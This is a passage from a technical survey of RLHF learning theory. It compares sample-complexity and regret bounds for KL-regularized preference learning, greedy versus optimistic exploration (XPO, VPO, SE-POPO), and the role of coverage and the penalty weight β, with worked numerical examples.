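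For a simplified version of PPO with linear features, on the order of C_ref/ε³ gradient steps are provably enough. In the problem where REINFORCE fails, this replaces an exponential number of steps with a polynomial one. If every constant is one, however, the exponential number is larger than the polynomial one only when ε is below about 0.006.

Kim and colleagues warn against regularising toward the previous policy because the changes add up, and after enough rounds the policy gives only the response with the highest reward. This suits Huang and colleagues, who want the highest average reward, but not Kim and colleagues, who want the best policy for a fixed penalty weight β. The two aims are compatible if the developer chooses the number of rounds in advance. For example, twenty exact rounds with β = 1 produce the same policy as one exact round with β = 0.05.

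It is less clear whether on-policy DPO suffers from coverage collapse. Huang and colleagues argue that it is prone to collapse when the reference model stays fixed. They note that a version that fits observed rewards with a squared loss has the same best policy as REINFORCE with a KL penalty. But two methods with the same best policy can behave differently during training. Kim and colleagues minimise a convex loss completely in each round, and with a large enough first batch their policy ends up close to the best one instead of drifting toward the second-best response. A developer who takes only a few gradient steps per batch does not have this guarantee. Huang and colleagues do not prove that collapse occurs with preference labels, or that resets reduce the number of labels needed.

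## Does the penalty for leaving the starting model remove the need to explore?

The KL penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference model, which leaves the learner less to discover. It also makes small errors in the reward estimates less harmful. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, so a learner whose estimates are off by e can pick a response that is worse by about e. With a penalty, the best policy divides its probability among several responses. A small error shifts that division only slightly, and the learner's policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to e². Since e shrinks like 1/√n with n labels, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of ε falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

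Some theorists have gone further and dropped the exploration bonus. Their theorems hold for any β, but the constants are small only when β is large. In that case the penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the starting model, so there is little to gain from exploring.

### Why the cost is squared

Suppose the learner's estimate r̂ differs from the true reward r by Δ(x, y), and the learner returns the best policy for r̂. The shortfall is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is also zero. The first term that survives in an expansion is therefore quadratic:

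J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/2β) · E_x[variance of Δ(x, y) over responses from π_f]

Here π_f is the best policy for some reward function between r and r̂. The formula contains a variance because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

In the two-answer example with β = 0.059, the best policy gives A and B equally often. Overestimating B's advantage by 0.1 lowers the penalized objective by 0.015, an error of 0.05 lowers it by 0.0049, and an error of 0.025 lowers it by 0.0013. Each halving of the error divides the reduction by more than three, and the factor approaches four as the error shrinks.

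Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used an expansion of this kind to prove the 1/ε rate for preference labels. They also proved that, even with good coverage, any algorithm may need on the order of

log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

labels, where N is the number of reward functions that the learner has to tell apart. The first term is the smaller one only when ε is below β. At β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the penalty reduces this bound by a factor of five. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, it brings no reduction until the developer asks for a shortfall below 0.001.

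### One batch for coverage, another for accuracy

The squared error in the formula is an average over responses from π_f, and no one samples from π_f. Zhao and colleagues get around this with two batches:

1. Label pairs from the reference model, fit a reward model, and compute its best policy.
2. Label pairs from this intermediate policy, fit the reward model again on both batches, and return the new best policy.

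The first batch has to be large enough for every reward estimate to be within about β of the true reward. An error of β changes a response's log-probability by at most a small constant, so π_f gives any response at most e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the intermediate policy does. The second batch then covers π_f up to that constant, regardless of the reference model.

For rewards between 0 and B, the batch sizes are of order

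first batch: e^B · D² · log N / β²

second batch: e^B · log N / (βε)

The coefficient D² is the largest squared error a reward function can have on one response, divided by its mean squared error on the reference model's responses. It can be much smaller than a probability ratio when responses share features, but it still has to cover every response. In the two-answer example it is 1,000. With β = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, and leaving out e^B and log N, the two batches need 400,000 and 20,000 labels. Another bound from Zhao and colleagues uses only local coverage, but its coefficient multiplies the total number of labels, which gives 20 million. They left open whether local coverage is enough for the additive form, which needs fewer labels.

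The saving resembles the one Kim and colleagues proved for on-policy DPO, where coverage also appears in a separate term, but here the learner updates its sampling policy only once. That suits developers who hire annotators in large batches, but nearly all of the 420,000 labels are used to compensate for the reference model's poor coverage.

### From √T to log T

The same curvature also makes regret grow more slowly. In the earlier analysis of dueling bandits, the regret in each round was proportional to the uncertainty u of the comparison, which led to a bound of order √T. With a KL penalty, the regret in each round is proportional to u²/β. The squared uncertainties add up to about d log T, so the total regret is of order log T.

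Heyang Zhao and co-authors proved this in 2025 for learners that observe numerical rewards. Their algorithm adds a bonus to each reward estimate and samples from the best policy for the inflated rewards. Its regret is of order d · log N · log T / β, where d is the eluder dimension. In the proof, if the bonus makes every estimate too high, the average squared error under π_f is at most the average under the current policy, which is the policy the learner collects responses from.

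*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows when the logarithmic rate applies. With K unrelated responses and numerical rewards, regret after T rounds is of order (K/β) log² T if T is at least K/β². For smaller T, it grows like √(KT), as it would with no penalty. Lower bounds match both rates up to logarithmic factors. With two responses, the logarithmic rate starts after 800 rounds when β is 0.05 and after two million when β is 0.001. For scale, Anthropic's team collected 22,000 online comparisons.

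Offline learning has the same two regimes. Qingyue Zhao and co-authors proved in 2025 that a pessimistic learner reaches the 1/ε rate when the data cover only the best policy. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, then found the exact dependence on coverage for S prompts and A unrelated responses, again with numerical rewards. If C is the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference model's, the shortfall after n samples is of order

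SAC/(βn) if n is above SAC/β², and √(SAC/n) otherwise

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. In the two-answer example, C is 55 at β = 0.1 and 769 at β = 0.05. The fast rate therefore begins at about 11,000 samples in the first case and 615,000 in the second. Weakening the penalty delays it twice over, through β² and through C.

### Acting on the estimate without a bonus

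Bonuses and pessimistic estimates are hard to compute for neural networks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a learner can reach the fast rates without either. Their learner is greedy, meaning that it treats its reward estimates as correct and computes the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus the penalty. This policy is still random. In each round, the learner draws one response from it and one from the reference model, gets a label, and refits its reward estimates.

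The proof rests on the limit that the formula for the best policy places on probability ratios. For rewards between 0 and 1, no candidate for the best policy, including π_f, can give a response more than exp(1/β) times as often as the reference model does. Small errors on the reference model's responses guarantee small errors under π_f, at most exp(1/β) times as large. Regret is then of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(NT)

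Wu and colleagues focus on the growth with T and acknowledge that the exponential factor may not be necessary. Ji and colleagues' paper on regret gives this factor as exp(2/β)/β. Even exp(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the factor determines whether the theorem is useful.

The offline version has an explicit constant. Given pairs from the reference model, a greedy learner needs at most

6 · exp(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ) / (βε)

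labels. For ε = 0.01, this is about 12,000 times the logarithm when β is 1, and about eight trillion times the logarithm when β is 0.1. A pessimistic learner's cost depends on the best policy's actual probability ratio, which is 55 in the two-answer example at β = 0.1. The greedy guarantee has to allow for the largest ratio that any reward function could produce.

Drawing the second response from the reference model simplifies the proof and also helps the learner collect useful comparisons. An unlucky first batch can leave on-policy DPO almost never giving B. After such a batch, the greedy learner would still get B from the reference model about once in every 1,000 labels and could correct its mistake. If its policy later gives B almost every time, most pairs still compare B with A, whereas on-policy pairs would mostly compare B with itself. But half of the responses people read always come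 from the reference model, which never improves, and the definition of regret leaves those responses out.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem with six responses, where its regret was slightly higher than that of methods with a bonus. They set β to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can then make a response at most 2.7 times as likely as it is under the starting model, so the experiment gives little evidence about weak penalties.

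### How β decides whether B matters

The two-answer example shows why a small constant and an easy problem go together. The third column below gives the shortfall of a learner that never discovers that B is better and so keeps the reference model.

| β | Best policy's probability of B | Shortfall from missing B | exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.0001 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.005 | 22,000 |
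| 0.05 | 77% | 0.073 | 490 million |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.398 | about 10^434 |

At β = 1, a learner loses almost nothing by ignoring B, and the greedy guarantee is strong. At β = 0.05, a learner that misses B loses 18% of B's full advantage of 0.405, and the guarantee is already too weak to ensure that a greedy learner will find B with any realistic number of labels. The guarantee is too pessimistic in this example, since 75,000 labels from the reference model are enough to identify B as better with 95% confidence.

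It is not too pessimistic for much rarer responses. Suppose the reference model gives some response once in 10^20 samples, and its reward is higher than every other response's by 1. At β = 0.02, the best policy gives this response 98% of the time. A greedy learner starts by sampling from the reference model and will almost certainly never see it. No label will raise the response's estimated reward unless it shares features with responses the learner does see. The penalty therefore removes the need to explore only if the developer is willing to leave such responses undiscovered. As the next section explains, at least some methods without deliberate exploration need a number of labels exponential in 1/β.

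### Judging only the top answer

A learner can identify the best response long before it has the right probabilities for all of them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* therefore measures only the reward lost by always giving the response the fitted reward model ranks first. This is close to what bandit theorists call simple regret. The paper assumes that the reward class is compact and contains the true reward, and that the best response beats all others by a fixed margin under every reward function in the class.

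Under these assumptions, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of offline labels from the reference model, much as it did for Chen and Tan. If a greedy online learner draws both responses from its current policy, its total loss stays below a constant no matter how many rounds it runs.

With centred rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, that constant in the online bound again includes a factor of exp(4/β), about 10^17 at β = 0.1. The offline bound has no such factor because its data come directly from the reference model. The theorems therefore give no reason to collect labels online. In a simulation with six responses and β between 1/3 and 1, the learner ranked the right response first well before round 100 in almost every case.

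Under this measure, a learner that ranks A above B loses 0.405 at every penalty strength β, even at β = 1, where missing B causes almost no loss by the usual measure. With a language model, finding the top-ranked response among 10^470 candidates is a further difficulty.

### Other penalties and imperfect reward models

Fast rates do not depend on the exact form of the KL divergence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, studied penalties of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The KL penalty corresponds to f(x) = x log x. With an exploration bonus, regret is of order

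c_f · d · log(NT) / β

where c_f measures how strongly a response's probability reacts to a change in its reward.

For the KL penalty, c_f is 1. Adding (x − 1)² to f gives a penalty much like that of χPO, and a short calculation shows that c_f is then between 1/3 and 1, so the bound improves by at most a factor of three. Part of this gain comes from changing the target, since the stronger penalty keeps the best policy closer to the reference model. For the forward KL divergence, f(x) = −log x, the same calculation shows that c_f is the largest probability ratio of any candidate policy, which can be as bad as global coverage. The theorem excludes total variation and the pure chi-squared penalty because its formula for the best policy does not hold when probabilities can reach zero.

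The same paper has a second algorithm that needs no bonus. It favours responses whose probability would change most if their estimated reward changed. It also includes some pairs in which one response is tilted toward high estimated rewards and the other toward low ones. Its shortfall after T labels is of order d/T, but only in the limit of large T, so the result gives no label count for a finite budget. In a simulation with ten responses, this algorithm did better than the one with the bonus, and plain greedy sampling was also competitive.

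All of these guarantees assume that the reward class contains the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, dropped this assumption for numerical rewards. If the best function in the class is wrong by at most ζ on any response, their algorithm's regret bound grows by a term of order Tζ²/β. Because of the curvature, this error is also squared, but more data cannot remove it, and a weak penalty makes it larger. With ζ = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the term allows an average shortfall of about 0.008 per round indefinitely. With ζ = 0.1, it allows 0.2, nearly three times what the untrained reference model loses in the two-answer example. The algorithm uses a bonus that includes ζ, so the result does not show that greedy learning works when the reward class is wrong.

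### When preferences go in circles

When preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no best response at all. Theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy tries to win comparisons against the other and pays the KL penalty for leaving the reference model. At the equilibrium, neither can gain by changing. The equilibrium policy has a familiar form:

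π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π*)/β)

where P(y beats π*) is the chance that people prefer y to a response drawn from π* itself. This chance takes the place of the reward.

The same β keeps the policy closer to the starting model in this game. In the two-answer example, B's chance of winning is 0.1 higher than A's against any policy, while B's Bradley-Terry reward is 0.405 higher. At β = 0.05, the equilibrium policy gives B only 0.7% of the time, compared with 77% under the Bradley-Terry reward. To reach 77% in the game, the developer would have to lower β to about 0.012, where exp(1/β) is about 10^35.

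Ye and co-authors (2024) proved that optimistic exploration can find a near-equilibrium policy with on the order of 1/ε² labels. Wu, Yang and colleagues lowered this to 1/ε with their greedy method. Because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the equilibrium policy also stays within a factor exp(1/β) of the reference model, so nearly the same proof works. The constants are worse, however. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has a factor of exp(9/β) in its regret bound, which is about 8,000 even at β = 1.

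Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor for preferences of the form

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(φ(y₁)ᵀ Θ φ(y₂))

where φ is a known vector of d features and swapping the two responses flips the sign of the expression inside σ. This model allows circular preferences. They proved that the cost is quadratic in the estimation error for any strongly convex penalty, using no special property of the KL divergence. With a greedy first policy, regret is of order

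d⁴ · log² T / (β · C_min)

leaving out the factor for the flattening of the logistic curve. If β is so small that this bound exceeds another one of order √T, the second bound applies.

C_min comes from assuming that the learner already has a policy whose responses vary in every feature direction. The learner draws the second response of each pair from this policy, which provides the exploration, so the policy that draws the first response can be greedy. C_min is the average squared feature in the least explored direction, and with d features it can be at most 1/d. The bound is therefore at least d⁵/β before the logarithms, which is a million for ten features at β = 0.1 and about 10^19 for 4,096 features. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could approximate the exploratory policy by sampling from several language models or at different temperatures.

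## When must the learner explore deliberately?

A learner that draws both responses from its current policy sees a rare good response only as often as that policy produces it. Training doesn't make that response more common than it was under the reference model until it has won a comparison. Xie and colleagues proved how long this can last for Online DPO, which refits DPO after every new label and draws the next pair from the new policy. They also designed XPO, a variant of DPO that explores deliberately and provably avoids the problem.

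### A better answer that never comes up

Consider again a prompt with a common answer A and a rare answer B. This time A has reward 1/2, B has reward 1, and the reference model gives B with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between two candidate policies: the reference model and the best policy. The proof has three steps:

1. Missing B is costly. A policy that always answers B has a KL divergence of log(1/p) = 1/(8β), so its penalty is 1/8 and its value J is 7/8. The reference model's value is barely above 1/2 when p is small.
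2. Comparing A with A does not help. Such a pair adds log 2 to the DPO loss under either candidate, so the two stay tied and Online DPO can keep the reference model.
3. B can stay hidden for a long time. A pair from the reference model contains no B with probability at least 1 − 2p. The chance that B is missing from 1/(2p) pairs in a row is at least 1/4.

For any β below about 0.087, there is therefore a reference model for which Online DPO can, with probability at least 1/4, stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The same argument applies to offline DPO and to versions that collect labels in large batches.

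The proof relies on breaking the tie in favor of the reference model. Gradient descent would do the same, because comparing A with A gives a gradient of zero, so a policy that starts at the reference model stays there.

The bound is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but about six at β = 0.05. Kim and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the theorem as stated gives a substantial bound only at the bottom of that range.

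However, its constants are conservative. Suppose A has reward 0 instead of 1/2, and the reference model gives B with probability exp(−3/(4β)). Always answering B then has value 1/4, the reference model's value is close to zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The last column below gives the number of rounds for this harder version.

| β | Rounds in the published bound | Rounds in the harder version |
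|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | does not apply | 900 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 1.6 million |
| 0.02 | 260 | about 10^16 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | about 10^32 |

Both versions require β to be small compared with B's advantage in reward. The number of labels is exponential because B can be exponentially rare and still be worth finding. Online DPO does not need exp(1/(8β)) labels on every problem with a small β. If B's probability is 0.001, B appears after about 500 pairs, whatever β is.

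### One extra term in the loss

XPO makes two changes to Online DPO. It takes one response in each pair from the reference model, and it adds a term to the loss. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the reference model as the current policy and an empty dataset.
2. In each round, draw a prompt x, one response y from the current policy and one response ỹ from the reference model.
3. Get a label for the pair and add it to the dataset.
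4. Choose the next policy by minimising, over all candidates π, the DPO loss on every label so far plus α · Σ log π(ỹ|x), where the sum runs over the reference model's responses so far.
5. After T rounds, return the best of the policies produced along the way.

The weight α is positive, so the extra term lowers the loss of a policy that is less likely to produce the reference model's responses. With α = 0, the algorithm differs from Online DPO only in the source of the second response.

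Step 5 requires comparing the policies. Xie and colleagues suggest using validation data, which would need labels that their theorem does not count. But their proof bounds the policies' average shortfall, so picking one at random gives a similar guarantee on average without extra labels.

### Why the extra term is optimism

At first sight the term only pushes the policy away from familiar responses. Its connection to optimism comes from the formula for the best policy, which rearranges to

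β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x)

Here V*(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest value of J that any policy can reach on prompt x. Compared with the reference model, the best policy gives higher probability to responses with reward above V*(x) and lower probability to those with reward below it.

Every candidate π is the best policy for some reward function r_π, and the same identity links r_π to a value V_π. Averaging it over responses from the reference model gives

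V_π(x) = E_ref[r_π(x, y)] − β · E_ref[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Labels give information only about differences in reward, so the average reward of the reference model's responses can be set to zero for every candidate. Then V_π depends only on the last term. A candidate that assigns a lower average log-probability to the reference model's responses implies that a higher value is achievable. XPO's extra term estimates this average from samples, so among candidates that fit the labels about equally well, XPO favours the one with the highest implied value.

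In the harder version at β = 0.05, the reference model gives B about once in 3.3 million responses, while the best policy gives it 99.3% of the time. The first pair almost certainly compares A with A, so both policies have the same DPO loss. The extra term is close to zero for the reference model and about −5α for the best policy, so any positive α makes XPO choose the best policy after one uninformative label. The next pair then almost certainly compares B with A. If B were worse, labels from such pairs would raise the DPO loss of the policy that favours B, and with a suitably small α XPO would drop that policy.

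### Coverability

With only two candidates, XPO has only one new thing to try. Coverability measures how many there are in general:

C_cov = min over μ of [ max over π, x, y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ]

The maximum ranges over every candidate policy, and μ can be any data source. XPO does not need to take the best μ as input or sample from it.

For a single prompt, the best source samples each response with probability proportional to the highest probability that any candidate assigns it. C_cov is then the sum of these highest probabilities over all responses, so it cannot exceed either the number of candidates or the number of responses.

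In the harder version, C_cov is at most 2, because an equal mixture of the two candidates produces every response at least half as often as either candidate does. The reference model's coverage coefficient is about exp(3/(4β)), or 3.3 million at β = 0.05. The exponential factor comes entirely from using the reference model as the source of responses.

This example favors exploration, because with only two candidates in the class, the learner already knows which rare response to try. Xie and colleagues have a second example, again with two candidates and C_cov at most 2, in which one of K responses earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Online DPO can fail for K/2 rounds if K is at most exp(1/(8β)). They state this for any reference model, but their calculation assumes that the best response has probability 1/K. If it were far rarer, the KL penalty could outweigh its reward.

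If the class instead contained, for each of the K responses, a candidate under which that response is best, C_cov would be close to K when β is small. Every algorithm would then have to try a large share of the responses. The √(KT) lower bound of Ji and colleagues for weak penalties reflects a similar limit, since it holds for all algorithms, including those that explore. Exploration saves labels only if the candidates have enough in common for one comparison to rule out many of them.

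Nobody can compute C_cov for a real language model, because that would require finding, for each of 10^470 responses, the highest probability that any setting of the model's weights gives it.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The class contains the best policy.
- For every candidate and every response, |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V_max/β. If the candidates are best policies for rewards between 0 and R_max, V_max is at most about R_max.
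- Each action leads to a predictable next state, as when a language model adds a token to its text.

With |Π| candidates and a suitable α, the shortfall after T labels is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T)

Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. β does not appear directly in this bound, and there is no factor like exp(1/β). So a developer who only wants high reward can shrink β as the number of labels grows and still reach near-optimal reward with polynomially many labels.

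The proof splits the shortfall of a policy π into two parts:

J(π*) − J(π) = E[V* − V_π] + E[error in π's implied reward difference between y and ỹ]

where y comes from π and ỹ from the reference model. The first part is positive only if π implies too low a value, which the optimism term discourages. The second part is the average error on exactly the kind of pair that XPO labels next. If the shortfall is large, the policy must be wrong about those pairs, and the new labels will count against it.

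Coverability limits how often this can happen. Call a response new until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C_cov · μ(y). Summed over all responses and rounds, the probability that policies give to new responses is at most 2C_cov. Once a response is no longer new, no candidate can give it a probability above its accumulated total, and the sum of later errors on it grows only like log T. This argument plays the role of the elliptical-potential argument for linear rewards.

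In the harder version at β = 0.05, the formula gives a bound of about 170 million labels for XPO to reach a shortfall of 1/8, with R_max = 1, 95% confidence and every unspecified constant set to one. This bound is extremely loose, because XPO finds the best policy after one label. Online DPO provably fails for 1.6 million rounds at this β, which is far below XPO's bound, so the two theorems prove that XPO needs fewer labels only when β is below about 0.04.

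The result extends in two ways. When rewards are linear in d features, a more general coefficient replaces C_cov, and the number of labels is of order d²/ε², as in earlier optimistic algorithms. Developers who cannot retrain after every label can use a batched version, which needs about V_max · C_cov/ε policy updates and still uses on the order of 1/ε² labels in total. In the harder version with ε = 1/8, that is 12 updates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

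### Why both responses should not come from the current policy

Xie and colleagues say that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring even when the reference model has good coverage. They give no proof, but a small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, A's reward is higher by 1/2, and β is 0.02. The learner chooses between a policy that favours A and one that favours B. If B wins the first comparison between A and B, which happens 38% of the time, Online DPO selects the policy that favours B. That policy gives A about once in 72 billion responses, so nearly every later pair compares B with B, and the mistake remains. XPO's optimism term would not reliably correct the mistake if it used the reference model's responses, because its average would be the same for both policies.

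If the second response comes from the reference model instead, about half of the later pairs compare B with A, and the labels soon reveal the mistake.

The theorem holds when the second response comes from any fixed source, not only the reference model. Another version of XPO draws the second response from a random mixture of all its past policies, so both responses can improve during training. The general theorem also applies to this version, but the proof that coverability controls the number of labels covers only fixed sources.

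### How greedy and on-policy sampling can also be enough

The results for greedy and on-policy sampling and the claim that deliberate exploration is necessary apply to different combinations of β and starting coverage, so they do not conflict. In the table below, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and the last column gives the average number of pairs drawn from the reference model until B first appears.

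| β | How often the reference model gives B | Best policy's probability of B | Shortfall from missing B | Pairs until B appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.0007 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.65 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3.3 million | 99.3% | 0.25 | 1.6 million |
| 0.05 | 1 in a trillion | 0.05% | 0.00002 | 500 billion |

In the first row, as in the previous section, missing B hardly matters and greedy sampling has its best guarantees. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that under a strong enough KL penalty, the randomness of the reference model provides all the exploration the learner needs. Its regret bound does not depend explicitly on the eluder dimension, which usually appears in bounds for optimistic algorithms. As the penalty weakens, the policy becomes more concentrated and explores less on its own, so an algorithm with added exploration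 can have the better guarantee.

The harder version suggests that the exp(1/β) factor in the greedy regret bound of Wu and colleagues is nearly necessary. Their learner has no bonus and sees only A until the reference model produces B, so it can fail for ½ · exp(3/(4β)) rounds if ties go to the reference model. Making B rarer brings the exponent arbitrarily close to 1/β, but the shortfall then shrinks.

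In the second row, B is valuable and common enough to turn up by chance in a first batch of a few thousand labels, so on-policy sampling can improve its own coverage from there. Kim and colleagues think the failure of Online DPO concerns the labels needed to reach that point, which their method also has to collect.

They also describe that failure, together with a related result by Foster and co-authors, as a limit on any learner that starts from the reference model. The two-answer proof does not support such a broad claim, because it covers only variants of DPO that don't explore deliberately. XPO also starts from the reference model, but the limit does not apply to it.

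Deliberate exploration matters in the third row, where B is valuable but too rare to find by chance. In the last row, B is so rare that the penalty makes it worthless, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. A developer can work out which row applies to a known response, but can't do this for a good response that nobody has thought of.

### Limits of the guarantee

The label count contains e^(4R_max) and log|Π|, as χPO's does, so the theorem gives no useful number for a real language model even if C_cov is small. Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R_max intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees share it. But later algorithms, covered in the next section, avoid it in some settings.

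The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of XPO's loss in every round. With fixed features, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can minimise it reliably. XPO's extra term can make the total loss non-convex, in which case gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues note that the loss is convex when β is at least about R_max, but expect it to become harder to minimise as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most. The loss is still differentiable, so developers can try to minimise it with ordinary training, which isn't true of most earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees.

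α is also hard to set, because its value in the theorem depends on C_cov and R_max. If α is too large, the optimism term overrides the labels, and if it is too small, XPO behaves like its greedy version for a long time.

The identity behind the optimism term holds for each complete response only if the next state is predictable. If transitions are random, a trajectory can earn a high reward through luck, which the policy's log-probabilities don't reflect. The assumption holds for a model that only writes text, but not for one that searches the web or talks with a user over several turns, because search results and user replies are unpredictable.

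## Do exploration bonuses do what their proofs promise?

XPO adds an exploration bonus to DPO's loss, which makes the learner try responses that the reference model rarely gives. Two other methods from 2024, VPO (Cen, Mei and colleagues, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*) and SELM (Shenao Zhang and co-authors), add bonuses to DPO's loss based on the same idea. Later work has raised three objections: the bounds in these methods' guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range, the bonus can cancel out or even discourage exploration, and minimising the loss may take too much computation.

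### The shared bonus

An ordinary learner picks the reward function r that fits the labels best. VPO instead minimises

(label loss of r) − α · J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest value of J that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the learner therefore picks one whose best policy scores highly, and samples from that policy. If the high score was a mistake, the new labels will show it.

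This bonus has a loophole. Adding 10 to every reward raises J*(r) by 10 but changes neither the label loss nor the best policy, so the learner could inflate its bonus without exploring anything. Cen and colleagues close the loophole by setting the average reward of responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, to zero. The derivation of XPO's extra term, with π_cal in place of the reference model, then gives

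J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Written in terms of the policy, the objective to minimise is the DPO loss plus αβ times the average of log π(y|x) over responses from π_cal. If π_cal is the reference model, the added term is the same as XPO's. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), SELM also uses this term in practice.

The offline version of VPO reverses the sign of the bonus, which turns optimism into pessimism. Its guarantee is weaker than that of the pessimistic methods for fixed datasets, because the bound also depends on how well the data cover the policy VPO learns.

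The online version has a more serious weakness. With rewards linear in d features, its regret after T rounds is of order

e^(2C + C/β) · √(K · d · T)

where C limits the length of the reward weights and K is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 160,000, and the number of labels grows with its square. Deliberate exploration was supposed to avoid exactly this dependence on 1/β, and XPO's bound does avoid it.

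The difference may come from how the two methods draw their pairs. XPO takes one response from the reference model, while VPO takes both from the current policy. VPO's proof has to relate errors on those pairs to errors on calibration responses, which can be up to e^(2C/β) times less likely under the current policy than under the reference model. The bound contains the square root of this ratio, e^(C/β).

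### When one answer nearly always wins

XPO's bound has its own exponential factor, e^(4R_max), because labels become less informative as the reward difference grows:

| Reward difference | How often the better response wins | Information per label, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

Large differences are common when a question has only one correct answer. Xie and colleagues called the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an online learner can avoid it by changing what it compares new responses with.

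Suppose the reference model's usual answer has reward 0, a good answer has reward 8 and the best answer has reward 10. The best answer loses to the usual one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the good answer loses to it about once in 3,000. Since almost every label records a win, the learner needs thousands of labels to tell the good and best answers apart by comparing each with the usual answer. If it compares them directly, the best answer wins 88% of the time, and about ten labels are enough by the Hoeffding calculation used for the two-answer example.

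XPO always takes its second response from the reference model, so its comparisons become less informative as its policy improves. The method of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, replaces the comparison policy in stages:

1. Start with the reference model as the comparison policy.
2. For T rounds, draw one response from the current policy and one from the comparison policy, get a label, and update the current policy.
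3. Make a random mixture of this stage's policies the new comparison policy, and return to step 2. Stop after about R_max stages.

SE-POPO also changes the bonus, replacing J*(r) with the probability, under the candidate reward function, that the candidate's best policy would beat the comparison policy. Each stage therefore targets a high win rate, and the proof can bound the error in win rates without converting it into an error in rewards, the step that usually introduces the exponential factor.

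High win rates lead to high rewards. While the comparison policy is still poor, the best response beats it almost every time, so a response with a similar win rate must also be clearly better than the policy's own responses. For example, if the best response wins 99% of comparisons and the new one wins 89%, the new one has a reward 2.1 higher than the response it is compared with. Each stage can therefore raise the comparison policy's reward by at least a constant amount.

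Once the comparison policy is good, a second result applies. Let y* be the best response and y′ the comparison response. If y's reward is at most 1 above that of y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

A small shortfall in win rate now guarantees a small shortfall in reward, at a cost proportional to R_max instead of e^(R_max).

The total number of labels is of order

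R_max⁷ · d · log(N/δ) / ε²

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. For R_max = 5, the factor R_max⁷ is about 78,000, compared with 490 million for e^(4R_max). For R_max = 10, it is 10 million, compared with 2 × 10^17.

The theorem resolves the question about exponential growth, but its bound is still too large to guide a developer. With R_max = 5 and ε = 0.1, R_max⁷/ε² is 7.8 million even without the other factors. Chen and colleagues assume that win probabilities, not rewards, are linear in d features of a pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win probabilities are a nonlinear function of rewards, so the d in the bound can be much larger than the number of reward features. They also extend the result to more general preference models, using a broader measure of complexity.

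The result also does not show that a fixed dataset can avoid the exponential factor. An offline learner whose dataset compares every good answer with a weak one cannot collect better comparisons.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of comparison policy directly, using ordinary DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave a final win rate of 91.2% against the initial model, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the reference model. They also describe a larger difference in average reward, although their table appears to swap the two final values. These results fit the theory that the learner gains little information from easy comparisons.

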